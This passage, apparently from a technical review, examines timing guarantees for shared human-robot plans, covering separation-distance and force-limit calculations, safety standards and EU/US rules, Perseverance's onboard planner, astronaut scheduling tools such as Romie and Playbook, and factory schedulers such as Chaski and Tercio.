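If nobody accepts a change, the robot keeps holding while people make a new plan. They might scrap the sealant and start again, or send the robot to another frame.

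### Keeping a safe distance

*Speed and separation monitoring* stops the robot before a person can reach it. A technical specification from 2016, ISO/TS 15066, defined the distance this requires. Kim and colleagues give the formula they used for their factory robot:

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + C + z_s + z_r

The table applies it to a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is moving towards her at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, so it stops half a second after it starts braking. The robot's speed, reaction time and deceleration are illustrative.

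| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(t_r + t_s) | How far she walks while the robot reacts and stops: 1.6 × 0.6 | 0.96 m |
| v_r t_r | How far the robot moves before it brakes: 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| b | The robot's braking distance | 0.25 m |
| C | How far part of her body can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| z_s | Error in her measured position | 0.05 m |
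| z_r | Error in the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| S | Required separation | 1.48 m |

The robot must begin to stop when she is 1.48 metres away. No term in the calculation of that distance depends on what she is supposed to be doing, so it protects her equally well at minute 8 and minute 13.

Most of the distance is what she walks before the robot stops, so a slower robot needs less because it stops sooner. At half a metre per second, this robot needs 0.84 metres. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) instead calculates the fastest safe speed from the current separation.

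The result is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a top human speed of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the required distance is about 0.35 metres. At 1.6 metres per second, it would be 0.53 metres.

The robot's braking, reaction time and sensing allowance also change with wear, load and floor condition. In an example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), braking weakens to 1.2 m/s², reactions slow by 0.06 seconds and the sensing allowance grows by 0.1 metres. The required distance rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. At a measured separation of 2 metres, the robot would be 0.86 metres too close. A robot that passed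 its tests without a panel should therefore have its stopping distance remeasured with one.

### Limiting the force of contact

*Power and force limiting* allows the robot to touch a person, but only at speeds low enough to avoid injury. The permitted speed depends on which part of the body the robot might hit, the shape of the robot's surface and whether the person can move away. A hand trapped against a table absorbs far more of the impact than one that can swing back.

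*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) lists energy limits for contact between a hand and a sharp edge: 0.02 joules if the hand is trapped and 0.375 joules if it is free. The arm in the paper's experiments had an effective mass of about 4.3 kilograms at one contact point. For that mass, the kinetic-energy formula, ½mv², gives maximum speeds of about 0.10 metres per second if the hand is trapped and 0.42 if it is free.

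This method suits light arms with rounded surfaces, but it suits the sealant robot poorly because a panel is heavy and has thin edges. Separation is the better protection for this delivery. The energy limit for a thin sheet and a trapped hand is 0.11 joules, so a robot and panel with an effective mass of 40 kilograms could move at only about 7 centimetres per second.

### Moving only when a stop is ready

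A fixed safety zone can be very restrictive because it has to cover the robot's fastest movement and longest stop. A robot that repeatedly checks whether it can still stop in time can work closer to people. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) does this as follows:

1. The robot starts from a full stop.
2. It plans one short step of movement, followed by a complete braking movement.
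3. It calculates all the places that the robot and each part of the person's body could reach during that time.
4. If these places do not overlap, the robot takes the step and returns to step 2.
5. If they overlap, the robot carries out the last braking movement that passed the check.

The robot takes each step only after verifying that it can stop safely afterward, so a safe stop is always available. It doesn't need to predict what the person will do. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds a similar check into the robot's controller by predicting the smallest distance between the robot and the person while the robot brakes. It assumes the person's acceleration stays constant and relies on a distance margin to cover jerkier motion.

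Thumm and colleagues' SARA shield adds force limiting, which lets the robot continue towards a possible contact if its energy will be below the limit for that type of contact. To test it, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each beside a stationary robot. They then simulated how far the robot would have got through its own movements under different safety methods. The last column of the table converts their averages into the approximate time for a movement that takes 2 minutes at full speed.

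| Method | Movement completed | Time for a 2-minute movement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 29 minutes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m per second | 38.5% | 5.2 minutes |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% | 3.4 minutes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 2.2 minutes |

A real robot completed 93.7% of the movement with SARA shield and 55.9% when it instead stopped at the last safe moment. In collision tests with a measuring device, contact forces stayed within their limits for all five body parts and four tool shapes tested.

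The proof behind SARA shield requires a tracking system with known error and delay. It also assumes that people do not actively move into a harmful contact, and that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, uses that figure for walking but 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. A sudden grab for a dropped tool could therefore be faster than the proof assumes.

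### What standards and laws require

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install robots in working cells. Part 2 includes most of ISO/TS 15066. Its annex on separation distance is now binding, while the annex on contact limits offers only guidance.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the one from 2011. The additions include safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance, and an interlock that prevents an unintended restart. The arm must stay in a safe position if the power fails. Integrators must document each safety function's response time and measure force and pressure where the design permits contact. They must also protect safety settings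 against unauthorised changes, which helps prevent a program that negotiates timing from altering them.

The standard has no clause on how long human tasks take. It covers only machine times, such as how long a sensor takes to respond or a robot takes to stop. A timing proof could still support the risk assessment, for instance by showing that the robot and the worker should rarely need the same space at once.

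Part 2 also excludes many settings where people and robots share plans, including space, medicine and the lifting of people. It does not cover the mobility of robots on moving platforms, so a sealant robot on wheels would need another standard for its driving.

Machinery that reaches the European Union market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the Machinery Directive of 2006, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). From that date the Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive and, as Murphy (2026) explains in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, applies directly in every member state.

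Cameras that detect people may also fall under the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, partly to reduce the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. This could affect a system that uses learned software to decide whether the worker has left the robot's path.

The United States adopts ISO 10218 as a voluntary national standard, R15.06. A version based on the new edition was due in 2025, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, has traditionally applied its general machinery rules to robots. None of these European or American rules appears to require a proof about task timing, or to accept one in place of a safeguard.

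### How stops change the timing guarantee

Protective stops lengthen the robot's journey, so the designer has to treat its travel time as a contingent duration whose upper limit includes the time needed to slow, stop and restart.

With a 2-minute drive, the sealant plan has 1 minute to spare. If reporting that she has finished takes 15 seconds, that leaves 45 seconds for stops. If someone must clear the area and press a reset button after each stop, and this takes 30 seconds, the plan has time for one stop but not two.

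Slowing the robot uses the same allowance for delay. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot that stops when a person enters an inner zone and regains speed steadily as the person moves from there to the edge of an outer zone. With boundaries at 1.5 and 3 metres, the robot runs at half speed when someone is 2.25 metres away. If the person stays there for 40 seconds, the robot loses 20 seconds. The researchers track where people stand, use the results to propose new zones, and then compare the cycle times. Planners could use the same records to decide how much delay to include in the plan.

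The designer needs to base the limit on the longest recorded journeys, as with human task times, rather than on average delays. Kim and colleagues recalculated their robot's stop zone every tenth of a second, and stops and slowdowns added 11% to total production time. An 11% increase would lengthen a 2-minute journey to about 2.2 minutes, which fits easily within the window. But most journeys may have no delay at all, while a few have a long one.

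The choice of protection matters a great deal. Based on the table of safety methods, a robot that stops at the last safe moment would take about 3.4 minutes to complete a 2-minute movement and would miss the window on an average run. However, the people in that experiment worked beside the robot the whole time, while the sealant worker can step back once she has finished.

Moving the holding point closer helps again. If the remaining drive takes 30 seconds instead of 2 minutes, the allowance for stops grows from 45 seconds to 2 minutes 15 seconds. The holding point must still be far enough away to meet the required separation while she works.

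No allowance covers every stop, because a person could stand in the robot's path for 10 minutes. The guarantee must therefore state that the panel will arrive in time if stops add no more than 45 seconds. The rule that the panel must not arrive before she finishes needs no limit on stops, because a stop can only delay it.

If the safety system requires a manual reset after a stop, someone first has to confirm that the area is clear. The executive then has to check the remaining time limits before the robot continues, because the sealant may have set during the wait.

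### When stopping is dangerous

Most industrial robots are safe once they stop and lose power, but a two-legged robot falls over without power. Ding and colleagues studied this problem at Siemens with a humanoid robot that moved small cubes beside a conveyor. When someone crosses a light curtain, the robot has to come to a balanced standstill with its motors on. If it has one foot in the air, it must finish the step first.

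Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walks 1.76 metres. When they cut communication with the robot in 12 tests, it always stayed upright but took up to 1.3 seconds to stop. If the link failed just as someone walked in, that person could cover about 2.1 metres before the robot stopped. They do not claim that the whole system is certifiable, because nobody has established how often the balancing software fails.

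A robot that holds a load has a similar problem even if it is fixed to the floor. Suppose it presses the panel against the frame while the worker drives the bolts, which should take her 4 to 6 minutes. The arm can hold the panel for 10 minutes before its motors overheat. If she is still working at minute 6, the robot must not let go or back away, but it also cannot wait indefinitely.

This plan needs a second way to make the panel safe, such as a support stand that takes 2 minutes to put in place. Someone has to start fetching the stand by minute 8. This deadline is fixed because it protects the worker, so any discussion about the rest of the schedule has to end before then. The robot should not lift the panel unless the stand and a person to fetch it are available. A stopped arm could also trap the worker's hand against the frame, so people need a way to move the arm without motor power.

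When a robot handles a patient, both stopping and continuing can cause harm. If it stops halfway through moving someone from a bed to a chair, the patient is left hanging, perhaps in pain or short of breath. The patient can remain safely only in the bed or the chair, so at every point in the transfer the robot or the staff must be able to get them to one or the other within the time they can tolerate. If a nurse takes longer than planned to prepare the chair, the robot should leave the patient in bed until it is ready.

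## Evidence from space operations

Space agencies have run plans with uncertain durations for years, but mostly for machines working alone. The Onboard Planner on NASA's Perseverance rover has run since 2023 and handles only the rover's own activities. Tools for plans that involve people have either run in simulated missions or left human planners to handle the uncertainty.

| System | Whose timing varies | Where it has run |
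|---|---|---|
| Onboard Planner, which schedules a rover's day | The rover's | Mars |
| Romie, which finds schedules likely to survive delays | People's | A simulated Mars mission in Utah |
| Playbook, with which astronauts arrange their own day | People's | Simulated missions and trials on the International Space Station |
| Maestro, which tracks spacewalk procedures | People's | Spacewalks from the Space Station |

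### A rover that revises its own schedule

Engineers used to send Mars rovers a fixed timetable. They had to guess how long each activity would take and add a margin, so the rover often sat idle. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took 28% less time than projected on average.

The Onboard Planner took over on Perseverance on October 5, 2023. Operators now send a list of activities, each with a priority, a range of allowed start times and any conditions, such as taking certain pictures only after a drive. Two programs on the rover then share the work:

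1. The scheduler takes the activities in order of priority. It gives each one a time that fits the constraints and the forecasts of energy and heating, then moves on to the next.
2. The controller checks once a second what can start. If an activity ends early, the controller can bring the next one forward. If an activity runs late, it pushes the next one back.
3. If a delay grows too long, the controller cancels the waiting activity's slot and the scheduler looks for another.

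*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) lists the events that trigger a new schedule: the start of a plan, the rover waking up, an activity failing or losing its slot, an activity ending early or late by more than a set amount, and a timer.

The scheduler never *backtracks*: it does not move an activity it has already placed to make room for another. Suppose a one-hour, high-priority photograph can be taken any time between 9:00 and 12:00, while a one-hour, lower-priority measurement must start at 9:00. If the scheduler puts the photograph at 9:00, it has to leave out the measurement, although both would fit if the photograph moved to 10:00. The developers accepted this because the rover's computer is slow and has other critical work to do. Avoiding backtracking keeps each scheduling run to an estimated 30 seconds or less (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*). To allow for its own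 running time, the planner also doesn't let any newly placed activity start until a short period has passed.

By September 25, 2025, the planner had built 10,688 schedules over 656 Martian days, averaging about 16 a day and ranging from 5 to 55. As of that month, no fault had forced operators to go back to fixed timetables. Chien (2026) reports in the talk *Trusted AI on Mars* that by December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 days and completed over 12,000 activities.

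### Rescheduling without a controllability proof

The planner handles uncertain durations by rescheduling when an activity takes more or less time than forecast. The developers do not describe testing a plan for controllability before it starts. They proved that the scheduler always finishes its calculation, but this does not guarantee that it schedules every activity.

The team's confidence in the planner comes mainly from testing. Parjan and Gaines describe a campaign that covered 154 requirements and found 57 anomalies, which the team resolved before or alongside the rollout. The testers also converted plans that Perseverance had carried out on Mars and ran them under the new planner. Chien notes that a model of the risk in activity durations could warn operators about brittle plans, such as one in which earlier delays might push a drive past its latest allowed start time. A controllability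 check would give a similar warning.

Rescheduling suits a rover partly because leaving out an activity usually sacrifices only some scientific data. Each activity can also have a cutoff time, at which the rover aborts it and runs a cleanup routine. If a photograph must end by minute 30 and cleanup takes 5 minutes, the next activity can start at minute 35 even if the photograph is unfinished. The software therefore enforces the upper limit on the activity's duration. The sealant worker's 12 minutes is only an estimate, because a robot cannot abort her work at minute 12 and ensure that she is out of the way.

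Perseverance's record is good evidence that software can manage uncertain timing for years with little supervision, but it provides no evidence about working beside people, since the rover operates on Mars with no one nearby.

### Calculating a crew's chance of success

Research on human schedules has used the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where volunteer crews live and work as if on Mars. *Robust Operations Management on Mars* (Saint-Guillain, 2019) begins with four tasks, A to D, that one person must do within two five-hour working days. The shortest schedule puts them in alphabetical order and finishes on the first day. But B must fit into the morning, and the schedule allows exactly an hour for A. If A takes a minute longer, B moves to the second day. C comes after B in this schedule but has to be done on the first day, so the project fails. If A is as likely to run over an hour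 as under, the project fails about half the time. Doing C before B takes an extra day, but A can then overrun by an hour or more without making the project fail.

Saint-Guillain calculates the probability of success exactly for one person working through tasks in a fixed order. The calculation assumes that the person starts each task as soon as the constraints allow, and restarts an unfinished task from scratch in its next permitted period. Let p(d) be the probability that a task takes d units of time. The probability that it ends at time t is then

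P_end(t) = Σ p(d) · P_start(t − d),

where the sum runs over all possible durations. The ending times of one task give the starting times of the next, after allowing for any permitted hours and compulsory waits. The probability that the last task ends at a permitted time is the probability that the whole schedule succeeds.

For example, suppose two consecutive tasks each take 1 or 2 hours with equal probability, and both must be done within 3 hours. The second task ends at hour 2 with a probability of 25%, hour 3 with 50% and hour 4 with 25%, so the schedule succeeds 75% of the time. The calculation stays manageable with more tasks because ten of them have 1,024 combinations of durations but only 11 possible ending times.

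This gives the success rate of one simple reactive strategy. It does not prove strong controllability, because the start times change with the durations. A crew that could also reorder its tasks would do at least as well, so the figure is conservative.

The real mission, in 2018, was too complicated for the exact method because seven researchers had 237 tasks over 13 days, and some tasks had to follow others within a maximum time. Saint-Guillain therefore approximated the probability, for instance by calculating it one day at a time. The crew used ordinary schedules, which assumed that every task would take its expected time, and revised them each evening. A later simulation compared ordinary and robust schedules for the planning problems from six days of the mission, testing each schedule on 100,000 sets of random durations.

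| True average task times, compared with the estimates | Ordinary schedules that held | Robust schedules that held |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 7.4% | 90.5% |
| Up to 10% shorter or longer | 4.9% | 81.6% |
| Up to 30% shorter or longer | 5.6% | 70.8% |
| From 10% shorter to 30% longer | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| From 30% shorter to 10% longer | 33.8% | 95.1% |

The robust schedules scored about 7% lower on the crew's own measure of quality, which included criteria such as having enough time between two field trips. This loss is small compared with the large gain in reliability. However, the simulation made ordinary schedules look less reliable than they were in practice, because it did not let the crew revise a schedule each evening.

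The fourth row matters most for work with people, who tend to underestimate how long tasks take. In that row, the true averages were typically 10% above the estimates, and even the robust schedules failed more than three times in four. The mean overrun on Apollo 14's first moonwalk was more than twice as large. Allowing for variation around an estimate gives little protection if the estimate is too low.

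### Astronauts who schedule themselves

The scheduling tool Romie grew out of this work. Saint-Guillain, Gibaszek and colleagues (2022), in *Romie*, also applied it to drug manufacturing and to a team of people and robots in a cave-exploration contest. Users draw tasks as boxes, link them with arrows, and enter a shortest, longest and most likely duration for each. Romie starts with one schedule, makes small changes and keeps those that improve it. It estimates each schedule's chance of success from a sample of random durations, because the exact method cannot handle constraints such as shared equipment or limited energy.

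In *Enabling Astronaut Self-Scheduling using a Robust Advanced Modelling and Scheduling system*, Saint-Guillain, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a crew could use Romie without expert planners. Eight volunteers, each with a research project, spent 12 days at the Utah station in 2022. Their initial schedule had 162 activities and an estimated 86.2% chance of success. One source of uncertainty was a bacterial culture that might need one, two or three days to grow.

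The 86.2% accounts only for variation in task durations, not for cancelled tasks. On the second day, bad weather cancelled a field trip, and the crew had to reschedule most of that morning's work. They also changed several projects during the mission and eventually completed all of them. Because the crew did not carry out the schedule that the 86.2% described, the outcome is weak evidence of whether the figure was accurate.

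The study mainly measured what the crew thought of the software. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating for efficiency fell from 1.16 before the mission to −0.66 on day 4, then recovered to 1.09 by day 12. The crew said Romie was not fully working at first and was hard to use without training. Each of them spent 30 to 60 minutes a day on it, which Saint-Guillain and colleagues consider too long for a real mission. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether Romie helped the crew get more done.

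The paper also explains why *what-if analysis*, a common way of testing plans, is unsafe. A planner finds a separate schedule for the best, average and worst cases. Because each schedule can be tailored to its case, this tests only weak controllability and can make a plan look safer than it is. The same researchers and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have applied their probability model to Perseverance's operations, but the developers' accounts of the Onboard Planner do not list the model among the checks on the flight software.

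### Why spacewalks are harder

Saint-Guillain's 2018 model gave every simulated spacewalk a fixed duration of 3 hours. Real spacewalks are among the least predictable activities in a mission, and several assumptions behind the sealant plan do not hold for them.

The most important assumption that fails on a spacewalk is that waiting is safe. An astronaut uses up oxygen, cooling and carbon dioxide removal capacity while she waits, at a rate that depends on how hard she works. Elston, Keller and colleagues note in *Review of Advanced Informatics and Display Systems for Extravehicular Activity Operations* that Apollo astronauts often used supplies faster than planners had predicted. If a suit holds enough oxygen for 8 hours at the predicted rate and she uses it 10% faster, it lasts about 7 hours and 16 minutes, so she must start back 44 minutes sooner. An ordinary STNU has fixed deadlines, so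 it cannot represent one that depends on how hard she works.

On the Space Station, an astronaut may work from the end of a robotic arm that a colleague inside controls. If the arm stops, she may be stranded away from the airlock while her supplies run down, so the plan needs a way to get her back within a known time.

Several people have to coordinate, and some of them learn of events late. Elston and colleagues expect delays of 5 to 14 seconds each way at the Moon's south pole, somewhat longer than NASA's general range for the Moon. A question to Earth would take 10 to 28 seconds to answer, even if the reply were immediate. There will also be periods with no contact. Variable-delay controllability could represent the delays if they had known limits, but it would have to treat a blackout of unknown length as if no news ever arrived. For the Artemis missions, which are to return astronauts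 to the Moon, NASA plans to have a crew member inside the spacecraft take over some of the support that mission control now provides.

Astronauts on the Moon also choose what to do as they go. Apollo crews often departed from the plan when they found something more interesting. A plan checked in advance would need a branch for each such choice, but planners can't foresee every detour that might be worthwhile.

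### How crews and controllers plan today

Planners in Houston schedule Space Station astronauts' days to the minute and work on each day's timeline for weeks beforehand. If an activity runs long, the flight director decides what to change, and might give a task to another astronaut or move it to another day. Saint-Guillain and colleagues describe planners reworking the next day's timeline overnight while the crew sleeps. This arrangement works because the Station is close to Earth and has a large team watching it.

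Controllers have used Maestro on Space Station spacewalks since November 2022. It helps them notice delays by comparing actual progress with the planned timeline, and it lets them rearrange the steps during the spacewalk. Elston and colleagues do not describe it as testing whether the new order would still work if there were further delays.

Playbook gives astronauts more control by letting them drag an activity to a new time or to another person's timeline. It warns them of conflicts, such as two people booked on one treadmill. This check is no stronger than a consistency test, because it uses a single timetable with the planned durations.

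Shelat, Homer and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Usability Assessment in Spaceflight Analog Missions*, studied Playbook with 32 people on eight simulated 45-day missions to a Martian moon. For half of the participants, the display shaded times when an activity would break a rule and suggested fixes. This half rated Playbook higher than the others did for efficiency (2.28 against 1.78, on a scale from −3 to 3) and dependability (2.34 against 1.73). They also gave it 88 out of 100 on NASA's preferred usability questionnaire, compared with 82 from the others, but with so few people a difference of that size could easily be chance. These ratings do not measure how often the crews' schedules held.

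There is less evidence about robots moving near astronauts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the Space Station that can plan its path, recognise images and avoid hazards. These abilities help it avoid hitting anyone, but they do not guarantee that it will arrive after an astronaut finishes a task and before a deadline.

NASA relies on limits and human review to plan Artemis moonwalks. *EVA Development in Exploration-Driven Human Spaceflight* (Caswell, Kostak and Young) describes how flight controllers and scientists work out a route together. The route must stay within a maximum distance from the lander, limit the time the crew spends out of sight of it, and leave minimum reserves of suit supplies. Engineers and scientists review the result, and the flight director approves it. On early missions, the crew will carry a printed map book and a small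 checklist on the sleeve. Rovers are under development, but the planning process described in the paper centres on astronauts on foot and includes no formal proof that the timing will work.

*Flight rules* settle some decisions in advance so that nobody has to argue about them during the moonwalk. They are like the list of requirements that the sealant robot may not negotiate, except that the flight director can waive a rule for a good reason.

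### Controllability checks in crewed missions

No crewed space operation appears to have relied on a checked guarantee of strong or dynamic controllability. An unpublished check is possible, but the published accounts describe expert review, margins and replanning. Among the tools that crews have used, Romie comes closest to such a guarantee, but it estimates a probability for a simulated mission. Pittman's scheduler for uncertain communication delays draws directly on controllability theory, but its human-spaceflight scenario ran in a laboratory.

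One obstacle is a lack of data, because an astronaut may do a particular job outside the spacecraft only once, whereas a factory worker may seal thousands of frames. Limits on how long the job could take would have to come from training, where people work in different gravity and without the same risks.

A check could still be useful for a narrow safety requirement. Suppose an astronaut must be back at the lander within 360 minutes, and the walk back takes 30 to 50 minutes. If she can stop work at any moment, leaving by minute 310 guarantees that she returns on time, even if there is no limit on how long collecting samples could take. If the last job takes 20 to 60 minutes and she cannot abandon it, she must start it by minute 250.

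Both rules depend on the 50-minute limit for the walk. On Apollo 14's second moonwalk, the crew became disoriented on an unexpectedly hard climb and gave up on reaching the rim of a crater. A limit on walking time therefore has to allow for getting lost, and there are no past walks at the lunar south pole from which to estimate the limit.

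## Evidence from factories and hospitals

Researchers have tested shared plans with real people in laboratories that imitate factories and have checked hospital workflows in theory, but they have rarely tested and checked the same plan. The strongest proofs about timing come from simulated work, while the robots that worked beside people relied on cooperation, replanning or safety equipment.

| Factory system | What it promises about timing | How it was tested |
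|---|---|---|
| Chaski, which picks the robot's next task | Deadlines hold if everyone makes choices that keep the plan workable | Laboratory trial with 16 people |
| Tercio, which schedules large teams | Deadlines hold if tasks take their expected times | Two small robots and simulations |
| FourByThree planner, which divides assembly work | The plan leaves the ranges of human task times intact | Simulated robot arm |
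| Pallet planner, a related system | The same, with replanning after an overrun | 30 runs with a real robot arm |
| Job-shop scheduler with a time buffer | Dynamic controllability within firm limits | Simulated delays |

### A robot that fetches parts unasked

Chaski is a plan-execution program for one person and one robot. Its input is the activities, their order, any deadlines, and the shortest and longest time each team member needs for each activity. Before work starts, it compiles the workable assignments and schedules into a compact form. During the work, it chooses what the robot does next and when, giving priority to choices that don't keep the person waiting. It reacted within 250 milliseconds, roughly human reaction time, on 89% of moderately sized test plans, compared with 24% for an earlier program.

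Shah, Wiken and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System*, describe a guarantee that every run can be finished and that every finished run satisfies the plan's limits. The guarantee holds only if the person, like the robot, acts in ways that leave the plan workable. If a deadline left the sealant worker 10 minutes for a task that could take her 12, such a plan would still count as sound, on the assumption that she would finish within 10. The guarantee is therefore weaker than dynamic controllability. Strassmair and Taylor, in *Human Robot Collaboration in production environments*, object that people would need to know at every moment how each choice affects the rest of the schedule.

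In the laboratory trial, 16 people each built three structures from blocks with the help of a wheeled robot about 1.2 metres tall. The person did all the building, and either partner could fetch bags of parts from the floor. Shah and colleagues used a pilot study to set the limits on fetching a bag at 15 to 30 seconds for a person and 65 to 120 seconds for the robot. Chaski decided what the robot fetched for eight of the participants, while the other eight told the robot which bag to bring.

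People who worked with Chaski spent an average of 6 seconds idly watching the robot, compared with 44 seconds in the other group. Their teams also finished faster, in 13.6 minutes against 15.4 on the first attempt and 11.2 against 12.1 on the second, but with so few people these differences could easily be chance. People who worked with Chaski agreed more strongly that the robot was trustworthy, but this was the only clear difference among 17 questionnaire statements, and about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance.

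The trial is good evidence that people wait less for a robot that takes the initiative. It provides little evidence about the guarantee, because it used a robot that needed orders as the comparison and mainly measured idle time and completion time. Conditions were also controlled. Participants reported each start and finish with set phrases from a script, and the researchers could bypass the speech recognition when it made mistakes. Participants could not switch tasks after announcing one, because Chaski could not replan.

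### Scheduling a whole team

Tercio, the scheduler that Gombolay and colleagues developed for aircraft assembly, handles much larger teams. An optimiser assigns tasks to people and robots, then a fast sequencer orders them. The two steps repeat, up to 25 times in the published tests, to look for a better schedule. Tercio scheduled 1,000 tasks for 100 workers in about two minutes. On problems small enough to solve exactly, its schedules were typically within 10% of the shortest possible.

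Much of the speed comes from a shortcut called the Russian Dolls Test. Two jobs that need the same robot pass the test if one job's deadline comes no later than the other's latest possible start. Suppose job A takes 4 minutes and is due by minute 10, and job B takes 3 minutes and is due by minute 8. A must start by minute 6 and B by minute 5, so the pair fails, even though the robot could do B first and finish both by minute 7. If A were due by minute 12, its latest start would be minute 8 and the pair would pass. The test can therefore reject schedules that would work, but Gombolay and colleagues prove that the ones it accepts are feasible.

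Feasible here means that the schedule works if each job takes its expected time. Tercio also returns a window of start times for each job, which absorbs small delays, and it reschedules after larger ones. It does not prove that the schedule will work for every human duration within given limits.

In the hardware demonstration, two small robots simulated drilling a mock fuselage. A worker asked for time to inspect the left half, and Tercio reserved that area and gave the robots other work. A simulation with five robots and 110 tasks added a robot breakdown and deadline changes. In both, the scheduler was given the length of an inspection in advance, but a real inspector who finds a crack may need much longer.

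Each robot in these demonstrations reserved its own work location and the adjacent ones to keep workers apart. Strassmair and Taylor point out that the version of Tercio they reviewed did not guarantee separation while workers moved between locations, and did not account for the time those moves take. The separation rules in safety standards would still have to protect anyone moving between locations.

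Strassmair and Taylor also handle plans that miss a deadline differently from Chaski. Chaski discards them, but in Strassmair and Taylor's design the robot keeps them, because a person may choose such a plan anyway, and if it had been discarded the robot would have no instructions for finishing the job. They sketch this for a person and a robot stacking four cubes and a triangle. The argument is sound for a production deadline, but not for a rule that keeps the robot out of an occupied workspace, where having no instruction to move is safer.

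### Timelines for shared assembly

A timeline-based planner creates a separate sequence of activities with flexible end times for the person, the robot and each tool, then links the sequences with timing rules. Cesta, Bernardi and colleagues developed one for FourByThree, a European project on robots that share a workspace with people, and described it in *A timeline-based planning system for human-robot collaboration in manufacturing domains* (2017).

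*Timeline-Based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (Umbrico, 2019) applies timeline-based planning to a task at a company that casts aluminium parts. Workers there open a small metal mould, remove a wax pattern and close the mould again. The robot undoes the nearest of nine bolts on the cover while the worker undoes the rest. The worker then lifts off the cover and turns the mould over, and both start on the other side.

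The planner decides both the start and the end of a *controllable* activity, only the start of a *partially controllable* one, and neither for an *uncontrollable* one. All human tasks are uncontrollable because a person may refuse a task or stop halfway through (Faroni, Umbrico and colleagues, 2023, *Optimal task and motion planning and execution for multi-agent systems*). Treating human tasks this way is more cautious than using an STNU in which the worker always starts when told. Robot tasks are only partially controllable because people can block the robot's way.

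Umbrico's system searches for *pseudo-controllable* plans, in which nothing else in the plan narrows the ranges given for human tasks. Every dynamically controllable plan has this property, but so do some plans that no robot can carry out. The sealant plan with the 4-minute drive is one of them, because the worker keeps her full range but the robot can't tell in time when to leave.

Umbrico warns that a valid plan may still fail if the program executing it starts an action at the wrong moment. One remedy is a *model checker*, a program that searches every possible behaviour of a system. It can treat the plan as a game against the environment and look for a rule that succeeds whatever the environment does. The tests instead used replanning. When a human task exceeded its longest expected time, the system let the robot arm finish its movement and then planned again from there. Umbrico tested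 the planner on procedures of 6, 10 and 15 tasks and ran the plans on a simulated arm, without workers.

In *Motion planning and scheduling for human and industrial-robot collaboration*, Pellegrinelli, Orlandini and colleagues (2017) used a similar planner with a real robot arm. A person and the robot prepared a pallet of parts in 12 tasks, of which three needed the robot, four needed the person and five could go to either. A screen told the person what to do next, and the person signalled each start and finish with a hand gesture. The researchers compared six ways of dividing the work and ran each five times.

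The job took 256 seconds on average when the person did all nine tasks that did not require the robot. When the planner could allocate three of those tasks, it gave them to the robot, and the average fell by a third, to 172 seconds. Letting the planner allocate two more made no clear difference. The person had been the bottleneck, and the gain came mostly from reducing their work, so a simpler planner would probably have produced it too.

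The limits on human times came from depth-camera recordings, and some were very narrow. Screwing in one component had to take between 61 and 67 seconds, about 5% either side of the midpoint. The motor-factory timings varied far more, so over a full shift a person's times would probably fall outside a 6-second range often. Generating a new plan took 4 to 40 seconds, and in the sealant plan 40 seconds would use up most of the minute the robot has to spare.

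Faroni and colleagues' planner also considers how much tasks slow each other down. For each pair of tasks, it adds up the extra time that each partner needs when both happen at once. If the robot takes 14 seconds instead of 10 because the person is close by, and the person takes 1 second longer, that pair adds 5 seconds. The planner then looks for schedules with little total work and little interference. When a person and a robot arm assembled a mosaic, the planner shortened the job compared with earlier methods. Other schedulers react only once the work is under way. Sandrini and colleagues describe a two-level design in which the upper level assigns and schedules tasks, and the lower level reschedules them when monitoring shows a need.

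### A time buffer with a controllability check

The clearest use of controllability theory in this group is *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft that appeared as a paper in October 2025. An optimiser assigns tasks to machines, software converts the schedule into an STNU and checks that it is controllable, and RTE*, the executive that Hunsberger and Posenato specified, then runs it. The tests covered four standard artificial problems with 12 to 55 tasks, with 500 runs of each schedule using random durations. On the largest problem, the controllability check took 0.9 seconds out of about two minutes, so leaving it out would save little time.

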